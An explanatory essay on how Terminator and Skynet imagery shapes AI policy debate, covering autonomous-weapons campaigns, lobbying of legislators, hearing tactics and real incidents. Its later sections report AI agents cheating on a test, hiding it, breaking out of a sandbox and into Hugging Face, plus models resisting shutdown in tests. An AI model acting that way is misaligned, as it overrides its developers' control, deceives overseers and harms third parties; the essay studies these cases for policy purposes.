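The Terminator films can also support an argument for armed robots. In the second film, a reprogrammed Terminator guards a boy and his mother, obeys the boy's orders and finally has itself destroyed to save humanity. Carpenter's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) lists this Terminator and R2-D2 from *Star Wars* among the lethal machines that audiences are happy to have on their side. Carpenter was answering critics who blamed Hollywood for public hostility to autonomous weapons. Some of her readers objected that these robots mostly look good because they fight bad ones.

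Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, who study how people imagine these weapons, analysed how the first two Terminator films portray intelligent machines. They then looked for the same stories in the written contributions that the United States made to the UN weapons talks between 2014 and 2022. They found hopeful stories about what they call "machine guardians". American officials had presented autonomous weapons as a way to shield people from physical harm, carry out the commands of human decision-makers and use force with superhuman accuracy, all of which the good Terminator does. Watts and Bode conclude that opponents of regulation, as well as supporters, can draw on stories from the franchise.

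Their study shows that the themes in officials' statements match those in the films, but it can't show where officials got them. Armed forces have claimed for decades that precise weapons spare civilians, and an official could write all of those statements without having seen the films. The study does establish that a government can answer "killer robots" with its own story about protecting soldiers and civilians, without having to defend killer robots.

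Watts, Bode and two colleagues later surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States, in the winter of 2022–23, about which stories of AI they knew (Bode, Huelss and colleagues 2024, *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*). In all four countries, more people knew the story in which AI provides smarter weapons to attack enemies and protect its makers than the one in which AI overthrows its makers. The uprising story was the second most influential in every country except Japan, where a third of respondents said none of the stories had influenced them. When asked what the standard stories left out, many Indian respondents named Indian films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*.

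The survey also included a question on whether fiction had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. Fifty-seven percent of respondents in India and 51 percent in the United States said yes. In France 39 percent did, although the article's conclusion lists France among the countries where most people said so. About half of the Japanese respondents were unsure. When asked to explain how fiction had influenced them, between 42 percent (in the United States) and 76 percent (in Japan) said they didn't know.

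People are poor judges of what shaped their opinions, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much films really influenced them. In the written answers, which are more informative, many people, especially Americans, worried that bad people would misuse the weapons or that the weapons would malfunction. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator image may be less influential than most people assume. They could draw no firm conclusion about its effect on support for regulation, and they surveyed the public, not the diplomats in Geneva. They also question how far campaigners can rely on the public conscience when so many people seem to know little about the weapons.

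### Slaughterbots

In November 2017 campaigners released a film of their own, *Slaughterbots*. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who devised the coffee-robot example, made it with the Future of Life Institute. In the film, which lasts under eight minutes, a salesman on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. News reports then describe swarms of the drones killing politicians and student activists, and nobody can say who sent them. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that the technologies in the film already exist and only need combining. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed the film in Geneva during that month's UN talks, and it soon had millions of views online.

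*Slaughterbots* avoided much of what campaigners disliked about the Terminator image. Its machines are small, cheap and not conscious, and they do exactly what their owners want. The fear is that anyone could buy them and carry out a massacre.

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that small armed drones were feasible, but he doubted that governments would mass-produce them for killing civilians or that terrorists could get them in such numbers, and he thought people would probably find a defence. Russell and three colleagues answered in the same magazine that mass-produced weapons tend to spread, that defences against swarms were unproven, and that a treaty could stop arms companies from mass-producing these weapons.

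Scharre thought the film was effective propaganda and a bad argument, so campaigners still faced the charge of scaremongering after making a more realistic film. But the two sides were now arguing about supply, defences and treaties, which a defence ministry can investigate, without anyone first having to explain that robots don't hate people.

### The talks since 2013

The campaign's first results came quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, urged countries to adopt moratoria, and 117 countries agreed that November to hold the first Geneva meeting, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Ninety countries attended the second meeting in April 2015, according to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

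After that, progress was slow. Governments set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017, and in 2019 they agreed on 11 non-binding principles. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that most others want. Wareham wrote in *Passing the Baton*, a farewell message published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that countries were growing frustrated with the lack of action. A conference in December 2021 ended without agreement to negotiate a ban. Bode et al. (2023) thought progress would depend on whether some countries were ready to lead a separate process, as others had done for earlier weapons bans.

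Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States voted for both but against the next one, in late 2025. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, which was also the deadline for the Geneva experts to finish their work, but as of late 2026 no treaty bans the weapons.

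### What the name gained and cost

The name attracted the press, as Wareham had wanted. Carpenter, who had no stake in the campaign's fund-raising, also thought it had affected coverage. It may also have helped put the subject on the UN's agenda, but that is harder to show. Article 36 had called for a ban seven months before Human Rights Watch did, with much less effect. Human Rights Watch had the more striking title, but it was also a far larger and better-known organisation.

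The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. No government department writes such a policy in two days, so Pentagon officials must have taken the subject seriously before the report about killer robots came out.

Governments agreed to talks within a year despite the label. They did not have to use it themselves, because the official term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Christopher Ford did put "Killer Robots" in the title of his 2020 State Department paper, which argued against a ban. An official could evidently take the subject seriously and use the campaigners' phrase while rejecting their demand. Wareham was probably right that no government wants to seem in favour of killer robots, but a government can avoid that by saying its own weapons are not killer robots.

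The name "killer robots" is vague. Bächle and Bareis (2025) observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that the official term is not much clearer, because people use it for anything from drones and robot soldiers to computer viruses. They argue that people fill the gaps with their imagination. Most people probably picture a killer robot as fully autonomous, whereas armies automate target selection gradually. A general can therefore truthfully deny having killer robots while buying weapons that leave fewer and fewer decisions to their operators.

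Campaigners also had to keep repeating that they didn't mean the Terminator, which took time. But these drawbacks don't seem to have decided the outcome. Russia, India and the United States have military reasons to resist a ban, and they would have had the same reasons if the campaign had chosen a less dramatic name.

### Why loss of control may be different

People who warn about loss of control can't simply copy this success. The campaign wants to ban machines that kill people, and "killer robot" is a crude but fair description of them. No phrase that short describes a commercial AI model that copies itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown. A listener who takes "killer robots" literally will have a roughly correct idea of autonomous weapons, but will look for the wrong thing if the danger is software.

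The campaign also asks governments to give up something that few people outside the armed forces want. Clearpath could oppose killer robots and keep selling other robots to its military clients. An AI company has much more to lose from limits on its most capable models, because the system that might escape control is also the product it sells. Governments that would be embarrassed to be seen supporting killer robots are usually proud to support AI.

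Human Rights Watch could show reporters a photograph of an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft and explain which rules of war a more autonomous version might break. Its lawyers didn't have to persuade anyone that a machine would resist its owners, the step that LeCun and others reject in the argument that people could lose control of AI.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons could also address their audiences separately, saying "killer robots" at a press stunt in London and "meaningful human control" to military lawyers in Geneva. A scientist who testifies before a Senate committee speaks to legislators, their staff and reporters at once, and a phrase chosen to attract reporters may be the only one anybody repeats.

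## How do speakers avoid or use the reference in a hearing or briefing?

Witnesses have a second or two to answer a senator who asks about Skynet, so they have to choose most of their words beforehand. Speakers have five main options, and each works differently in public and in private.

| Response | In a public hearing | In a private briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing of films | Gives reporters no film to quote, but a senator may bring one up anyway | Saves time, but the listener may be silently picturing robots |
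| Reject the comparison | Quick and sober, but can sound like "there is no danger" | Leaves time to explain the real concern, but may make the listener feel foolish |
| Accept it and correct it | Explains resistance to shutdown in seconds, but reporters may quote only the acceptance | Lets the speaker find out which part of the film the listener means, but the film may take over the meeting |
| Joke and move on | Eases tension, but the joke may be all that anyone remembers | Builds rapport, but may brush aside a real question |
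| Offer another picture | Can point towards a remedy, but may look like a dodge | Can suit the listener's interests, but the talk may drift to the other subject |

Nobody has tested which of these responses works best with officials. Most of the evidence comes from advocates describing their own meetings, which they tend to think went well.

### Leaving out the film, or leaving out the danger

A speaker can describe loss of control without mentioning a film, as Samuel Hammond did when Nancy Mace asked what worried him most. But listeners may think of one anyway. Jay Obernolte told WTOP that decades of science fiction had "informed or misinformed" many people's impressions of AI.

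Some speakers have also played down loss of control itself. In May and June 2023 an advocate who writes as Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff while working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes a typical meeting, in which Orpheus introduced the group, said the focus was global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused for questions. Loss of control was one item in a list of dangers and rarely the main point. Looking back, Orpheus would emphasise it more.

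Orpheus had half expected staff to say that extinction sounded like science fiction, but found them surprisingly open-minded. In Orpheus's paraphrase, some even said they were "quite worried about SkyNet-like AIs" and were glad other people were working on the problem. These staff used the name for something they seriously feared, which is some evidence that it doesn't always get a laugh.

They also had no plans to work on the problem themselves. Orpheus estimated that a staffer has about a hundred priorities. Only about one office in ten was thinking of introducing or helping to lead AI legislation, and Orpheus met roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help. Many offices asked for a draft bill. Orpheus didn't have one and later wished for one, because people seemed to take advocates more seriously when they brought a bill. For these offices,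 a draft bill might have mattered more than anything the speaker said about films.

Another group that lobbied Congress found staff much less open to a ban, and reported that talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares" and a rapid end to the meeting. One of its members guessed that Congress would consider a ban by the United States alone only after protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, though smaller protests might be enough if Britain, the European Union and China would credibly join. The staff apparently thought a ban was impossible, so describing the danger differently might not have helped.

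Nate Soares thinks advocates make a mistake when they replace superintelligence with subjects that sound safer, such as job loss or terrorists who use chatbots. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that listeners notice when a speaker is pushing a secondary concern and conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. That is his impression from meetings, and he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics. His other main argument is that a law against deepfakes would do nothing about a machine that resists being switched off. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone reacts.

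Orpheus's list included loss of control, and many people sincerely worry about several dangers at once, so the list was not a deception of this kind. But an official who hears six dangers in ten minutes may remember the most familiar one.

### How ControlAI briefs parliamentarians

ControlAI puts the most frightening claim first. Leticia García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to British parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. According to García Martínez, 42 percent of the sample sat in the House of Commons and 35 percent in the House of Lords. Most of the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

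In her earlier account, García Martínez says that a speaker who opens by claiming that AI poses an extinction risk will be asked "How so?" and then has to prove it, which is hard for a stranger from a campaign group. She instead opens by quoting the 2023 statement on extinction, which Orpheus had helped to draft, and handing over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians read it and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. She then asks what could have worried the people who build the technology, which leads into an explanation of how they build it.

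Her phrase for this is "AI is grown, not built", and she adds that looking inside an AI system reveals little about how it works. She advises explaining this before mentioning that some systems can scheme. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown.

Explaining training before describing a scheming machine probably makes listeners less likely to think of films. In the first minute they have little else to compare such a machine with, but ten minutes later they can connect it to what they have just learned about training.

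García Martínez also corrects the belief that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, sometimes before anyone has expressed it. A system may scheme because it has worked out, correctly, that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach its own long-term goals. She does not mention films here, but Skynet's self-awareness is a likely source of the belief. The correction takes one or two sentences, so it would also fit into a hearing.

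For evidence, she uses tests by Apollo Research, which examines AI models for deceptive behaviour. She recommends a *Times* article about the tests and a video that explains the main results in under two minutes. According to the article's headline, ChatGPT had "tried to stop itself from being shut down", as Skynet does in the film. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles she brings. With a printed headline about a real test, a speaker can convey the most relevant part of the plot without naming the film.

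She warns that her comparison of AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft can turn the meeting into a discussion of bridges. Mentioning *The Terminator* could divert a 45-minute briefing in the same way, perhaps more easily, because most people enjoy talking about films.

Some listeners think AI is too weak to be frightening. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez often jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better feel for what is coming than any polished pitch. Robots give a misleading picture of loss of control, but they may help convince a sceptic that machines are becoming capable.

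She kept the word "extinction" in ControlAI's own statement because she thought it was accurate and because only a small number of people had advised against it. She will change a minor point on limited evidence, but wants much more evidence before she changes a central one. Advocates who hear from one or two officials that Skynet sounds silly could apply the same rule.

### What ControlAI's results can tell other speakers

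In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three lawmakers she had met had backed the statement. A year later lgonza and a co-author put the rate at about 48.5 percent and the total at 125 supporters. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest.

The rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting or before it started. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5 percent of 160 is about 78, so about 45 of the 125 supporters seem to have signed before or without a briefing. Some of these may have signed because of introductions from colleagues or emails from constituents, which have little to do with how well anyone explains AI.

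ControlAI is also judging its own work, with no comparison group. Parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the email. lgonza's assessment compares the campaign with eight others in Britain, on subjects such as climate change and a referendum on Europe. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge how quickly ControlAI recruited supporters, but it can't show whether a statement without "extinction", or a briefing that mentioned Skynet, would have recruited more.

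The statement also made a fairly modest request. It used the strongest possible word for the danger but asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The government had already promised this, so many parliamentarians could support it without any change of policy. The congressional staff who gave blank stares, by contrast, had heard about a ban. ControlAI has since moved on to arguing for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the 125 signatures do not measure support for that.

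García Martínez and Orpheus both warn that polite officials won't tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. García Martínez therefore counts what people do afterwards, such as signing the statement or introducing her to a colleague. A speaker who wants to know whether a film reference worked should do the same, because a smile could mean amusement, interest or good manners.

### Turning the comparison down

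Obernolte (May 2023) rejected the comparison in a typical way in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*. He described two images from films and sensational news: his usual robots with red laser eyes, and "a nuclear apocalypse instigated by sentient computers", which is almost exactly the plot of *Terminator 2*. He then wrote that AI was "something completely different", with risks that were "far more abstract, but still equally concerning".

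This would work well in a hearing. It takes a few seconds, and a speaker with a degree in AI sounds authoritative when dismissing a film. But it gives listeners two vivid images of things that aren't the danger and describes the actual danger only as "abstract". Obernolte has been more specific elsewhere. In Fox News' *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*, he said he loses sleep over a surveillance state like the one China is attempting, and over companies that use their hold on data to monopolise AI. In a later talk, he used the robots to show how serious his own concerns were. He said that misinformation and other misuse were, taken together, "probably just as consequential as an army of evil robots", according to Broadband Breakfast.

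Representative Jay Obernolte dislikes the comparison but does not oppose regulation. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, according to a statement on his *Media* page.

Rejecting the Terminator comparison suits a witness who ranks AI ending humanity below nearer problems. It is riskier for one who thinks loss of control is the main danger and must then describe a machine that resists being switched off, as Skynet does. A speaker has time in a private briefing to explain which parts of the film are misleading, but the evening news may have time only for the denial.

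### Jokes and embarrassment

A joke about the film can relax an audience, and Tom Malinowski's jokes about cyborgs did not visibly weaken his legal argument about killer robots. But he was writing for fellow specialists who had plenty of space to reply. A witness who jokes at a hearing and then says that millions of people could die has to change tone quickly, and some listeners will wonder which part was serious.

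Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people copy a speaker's attitude, so if the speaker seems ashamed of a belief, listeners treat it as shameful. On this view, a witness can safely joke about the Terminator's metal skeletons, but a joke that apologises for being worried, such as "I know this sounds crazy, but", is harmful.

Soares suggests telling a senator, "you don't have to agree with me", then stating the belief plainly and offering to go through the reasons. One commenter replied that speakers should not treat a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, because the listener may feel treated like an idiot. The commenter tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, and finds that people accept the claim that AI is a huge deal more readily than the claim that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that speakers should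 take account of what the listener already believes. This advice is useful for answering questions about Skynet, since most people who ask will know the film's premise but not the real argument.

Officials' own jokes can be hard to interpret. When Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk about killer robots, Soares thought Cruz was being a bit dismissive. Some of Soares's friends took the question as a bad sign, but Soares took it as a good one because Cruz had at least started to think about the danger. Musk replied with a number. A speaker doesn't have to decide who is right, because a serious answer works whether or not the senator is joking.

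### Opponents have their own fiction

People who oppose AI regulation also use fiction. David Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar when he appeared on a podcast from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, on 3 November 2025 (a16z, *David Sacks*, 2025). Analytics Insight quotes him as saying of the danger from AI, "It's not the Terminator; it's 1984."

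Sacks was referring to George Orwell's novel about a government that watches its citizens and falsifies the past. In *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, DeSoto quotes Sacks explaining that he had come to think the phrase "woke AI" trivialised the problem of AI that lies and "rewrites history in real time" to suit the people in power. One of his examples was Google's Gemini model, which in February 2024 produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's founding fathers.

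Sacks has been fairly consistent about this, although the emphasis has moved from biased chatbots to government power.

- In August 2025 he declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and argued that an uncontrollable superintelligence had not appeared, according to Fortune (2025).
- In May 2026 he said the biggest danger was that the government would use AI "to surveil us, control us, censor us", Benzinga reported.
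- In June 2026, after leaving the czar's post, he used "Orwellian" to attack government ownership and control of AI, according to Fortune (2026).
- In September 2026 he said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic." CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* described him as Trump's top adviser on AI.

His worry about governments is reasonable. Governments have spied on and censored people with much weaker tools, whereas no AI system has taken over a country. A law that lets officials shut down AI models also gives those officials a power they could abuse.

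*1984* and *The Terminator* are both fiction, so anyone who dismisses Skynet because it is fictional would have to dismiss Big Brother for the same reason. The two dangers, officials misusing AI and AI disobeying them, can also exist together. Evidence that officials might misuse an obedient AI does not show that every AI will stay obedient. A government that built one system to watch everybody and connected it to everything would face both problems.

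A witness who hears the Orwell comparison can agree with it and say that a shutdown law should require a court's approval or expire after a few years. The witness could then return to the question of what happens if the system doesn't shut down. Arguing about which book or film is more realistic would use up the time without telling the senator anything about AI.

### Choosing another picture

Sacks's comparison suggests a remedy, limiting the government's role, and other comparisons suggest remedies too. Stone describes an experiment in which 500 people read the same crime statistics in different language. Those who read about criminals as beasts hunting for victims tended to want more police and prisons, while those who read about crime as a virus were more likely to favour education and social reform. The subject was crime and the participants were not officials, but the result is still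 a reason for speakers to consider what a comparison will make people want to do.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States, many of them from committee meetings. Industry speakers almost always described a race. Advocates and academics used many different images, often of war. Stone argues that war language raises the stakes but needs a believable enemy and some idea of victory. If advocates supply neither, he thinks, people are likely to decide that the enemy is China and that American companies must win.

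*The Terminator* is a war story whose enemy is a machine that doesn't exist yet, so it could lead a legislator looking for a real opponent to settle on a foreign country. When JD Vance was asked about pausing AI, he turned to China, although he had other reasons to think about that country. Stone's account of how the public reaches this conclusion is his interpretation of texts and opinion polls. He did not test how people respond to different images of AI, and he offers to help organisations with their messaging.

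Plainer images bring more practical ideas to mind. Comparing AI to a bridge suggests that it should be proven safe before anyone uses it, and calling it "grown, not built" suggests that someone should test the result. Even the word "rogue" can help, because people already know that an employer may have to pay for what a rogue employee does. At the September 2026 hearing on "rogue" AI agents, Josh Hawley promoted a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents, Roll Call reported.

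Comparing AI to bridges or medicines has a serious weakness. A medicine can have hidden side effects, but neither a bridge nor a medicine can deliberately resist inspection or conceal its faults. A speaker who relies on these comparisons may persuade a legislator that AI needs safety tests without explaining that a system might behave well only during tests. Skynet illustrates that kind of resistance better, though it suggests a worse remedy.

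### "Is this Skynet?"

Suppose a computer scientist is testifying for a bill that would require companies to test their most capable AI models before release and keep a reliable way to shut them down. A senator with one minute left asks, "Is this Skynet?"

The scientist could reject the comparison: "No, Senator. Skynet is fiction, and nobody here is worried about an army of robots. The concern is that companies are building systems they may not be able to correct." This sounds sensible, and the last sentence summarizes loss of control fairly. But a reporter may quote only the first two words, and the senator could reasonably ask why the country needs the bill. The answer is also slightly misleading, because the scientist is worried about something that happens in the film. If another senator reads out a warning about extinction from the scientist's own work, the "No" will look evasive.

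The scientist could accept the comparison and correct it: "In some tests, AI systems have tampered with their own shutdown controls. That part of the film is a fair picture, but the robots aren't. A machine can resist being switched off without waking up or hating us, because it can't finish its job once it's off." This takes about 20 seconds and gives the evidence and the reason for the behaviour. It starts with the tests so that a reporter who wants one sentence can use that one. The risk is a headline saying that a scientist told the Senate Skynet was a fair picture. The senator may also think such behaviour is more common than it is, so the scientist should be ready to add that most systems in most tests have followed the rules.

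The scientist could instead say, "I'd compare it with a new medicine. The company has to show that it's safe before anyone can buy it. This bill would ask the same of the most powerful AI systems." The senator can repeat this to voters and knows what the bill is for. García Martínez learned how much that matters when a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" But the scientist has not answered the senator's question, and the senator may ask it again. The comparison also omits that the system might resist, so the senator may imagine an ordinary faulty product. An opponent could then spend the remaining time on how slowly regulators approve medicines.

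The second answer seems best for a witness who gets only one chance, because it is truthful and explains the point people most often miss. The last sentence of the third answer could follow it if time allows. A witness whose main concern is biased hiring software should choose a different answer, since the shutdown scene has nothing to do with that.

When a senator mentions Terminator in a private briefing, the scientist can first ask, "Which part of it?" One senator may mean robots, another may mean computers in charge of nuclear weapons, and a third may want to know if the shutdown scene could happen. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff welcomed a chance to ask "silly questions". The briefing that Bernie Sanders arranged for senators, which Stan described as private, offered a similar chance.

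A scientist can use the film in private and leave it out in public, but the claims have to match. García Martínez's rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat", and she warns that people notice when a message changes with the audience. If a scientist tells a senator in private that Skynet's resistance to shutdown is a fair picture of the risk, then says on camera that the film has nothing to do with AI, the senator will have good reason to doubt both statements.

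## Does the association change when real incidents resemble the films?

For decades, a witness asked about Skynet could answer that no machine had ever done such a thing. Two recent news stories made that answer harder to give. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that had attacked its own operator, and the story spread around the world before he took it back. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents actually did break into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

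### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference on air combat a story about a drone that attacked its operator. The story reached the public through the *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a report by the organiser, the Royal Aeronautical Society. Willison (2023) copied the key passage onto his blog on 1 June. In Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result. It decided that the human's refusals were getting in the way, and attacked the human. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said, according to Task & Purpose's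 *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*.

Hamilton's story resembles Stuart Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee, except that the drone's goal is to destroy missile sites. The story also combined two debates that officials need to keep separate, one about autonomous weapons and the other about AI systems that resist human control. People who worry about autonomous weapons often want a human to approve every strike. The drone in Hamilton's story already needed that approval, and it killed the operator who withheld it.

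Hamilton's quoted remarks do not mention Terminator, but others linked them to the franchise. Digby's Blog's *Air Force denies AI “killed” operators in simulation* shows that the Society had put them under the subheading "AI – is Skynet here already?". Task & Purpose opened its report with the speech from the first film about a machine that can't be bargained with. Another defence site's report, TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, said the anecdote sounded straight out of the franchise. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, recall social media "awash in references to Skynet".

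On 2 June the Society added a notice to its report. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force had never run it. An Instagram video posted the same day still presented the story as real and said the drone "had a mind of its own". PolitiFact published its correction, Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (2023), three days later.

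Hamilton maintained that the scenario was possible, and Stratton and Kehrt note that his correction did not rule it out. The argument was therefore as strong or weak as it had been before he spoke, but it no longer had the reported observation, which was the only thing that had made it news.

### "Skynet Day"

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced a break-in on 16 July 2026 and said it suspected an AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had found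 ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the Hugging Face hack an "offshoot" of that larger effort.

The Associated Press reported on 26 July that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July. That was the day after OpenAI's disclosure and nearly a week after Hugging Face's, so the nickname marks when people were reading about the hack. The reporters, Kellman and Bahr, quoted nobody who used it, so it is hard to tell how common it was outside the newsroom. They compared the breakout to scenes from *Aliens*, *Jurassic Park* and *2001*, then wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

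Outlets ran their story under different headlines. Fortune wrote that James Cameron had tried to warn us, while the Detroit television station WDIV used the milder *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*. WDIV filed the article under Entertainment, although it reported a real crime against a company. This is a literal example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about in 2007, that people treat discussions of AI as entertainment.

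The comparison was partly accurate. The agents acted against their developer's wishes, worked together and tried to avoid discovery. Some even planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). But they were mostly after a better test score, nobody died, and OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype involved. The company failed to restrain its agents for several days because it did not know what they were doing, but it could still switch them off once it found out, whereas Skynet's operators could not stop it even though they knew what was happening.

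### The words officials chose

Most of the officials who responded described the hack as a security failure.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Words for the incident | Film in the quoted words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Sen. Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | "Unprecedented security incident" | No |
| 3 August | Reps. Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat) | "Serious AI security incident" | No |
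| 6 August | Opinion article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website | "Warning shots", models "escaping their cages" | No |
| 10 August | Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) and 28 colleagues | "Deeply troubling cybersecurity incident" | No |
| 9 September | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | "Surreal", "rogue operation" | No |
| 10 September | Sen. Josh Hawley (Republican) | "Going rogue" | No |
| 30 September | Marius Hobbhahn, witness | "Warning shots" | No |
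| 30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo, witness | A "Swarm" | *Jurassic Park* |

The kill-switch bill from Representative Lieu and Nathaniel Moran uses the term "loss-of-control scenario", according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, published by Lieu's office. The term covers a risky action that the developer did not intend, even if the system can still be shut down. This lets the government step in while a shutdown can still work.

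In remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell told a hearing that the model had broken out of its "sandbox", the engineers' word for a closed test environment. Ogles and Ramirez, who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee from opposite parties, wanted to know how the models got round their safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, uses the image of an animal and makes the legal argument that a human who did the same would have committed a felony.

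The 23 numbered questions in the letter released by Representative Casar's office (2026) cover much of Skynet's story in the language of an audit. Casar and his colleagues asked whether the agents had reasoned about avoiding "detection or shutdown". They also asked whether any model had tried to undermine OpenAI's control of future models or had left notes for later ones to find. Valerie Foushee, who in 2023 had wanted Congress to put bias and privacy ahead of science-fiction "distractions", signed the letter. She did not have to abandon that position to sign, since a break-in at a company is a present harm. But in 2023 many of her colleagues would have considered these questions a distraction.

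Blumenthal, who has long told audiences that AI is not science fiction, did not say so this time. He asked Sam Altman for a list of every escape and an explanation of how OpenAI had missed nearly 20,000 messages its agents left on public websites. Hawley's letter went further than any of the others. Curi reported that in it Hawley told Altman that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hawley used such warnings to strengthen the case for his inquiry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). The chairman's decision to include the estimate suggests he was not trying to avoid ridicule.

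The missing film references are weaker evidence than they look, because members of Congress seldom mention films in formal letters, and lawyers and committee staff draft much of what they sign. Most of the officials who had named *The Terminator* in earlier years did so aloud, at a think tank or to a reporter. Spoken remarks are therefore a fairer comparison, and the main occasion for them was the hearing on 30 September.

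### Kokotajlo at Jurassic Park

Five witnesses testified to Hawley's subcommittee. One of them, Chris Painter, wrote in his statement that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI, and he left partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He never mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a five-minute talk about what might come next.

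Kokotajlo began with a claim senators could check, that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies plan to automate the rest of their research too, and he put the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company with automated research would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger. People would then be like a board of directors whose employees are all AIs, relying on those employees to explain what they were doing.

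He then used the hack as his example of a system that pursues the wrong goal and hides it. He said the agents knew they were going beyond their task and did it anyway. They had also had some safety training and reasonable-looking scores on behavioural tests. He gave three reasons to expect such problems to become harder to notice: AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and their hacking skills could help them cover up the evidence.

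Kokotajlo brought up Jurassic Park only when he turned to remedies. OpenAI had let METR spend six days on its premises investigating one incident, although there had been others. He compared this to visiting the park to look into a worker's death and being forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

The dinosaur comparison is a shrewder choice than Skynet. Listeners won't think that AI systems are literally dinosaurs, so it needs no correction. It also fits the facts better, because a private company built something it could not contain and then restricted the inspectors. The comparison supports the remedy he was asking for, which is to let investigators see everything. It doesn't convey the idea of a system that understands the inspection and works to defeat it, but he had explained that plainly a minute or two before. He made no film comparison for his other request, that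 companies cut the share of their computing power spent on AI research from around half to about 10 percent.

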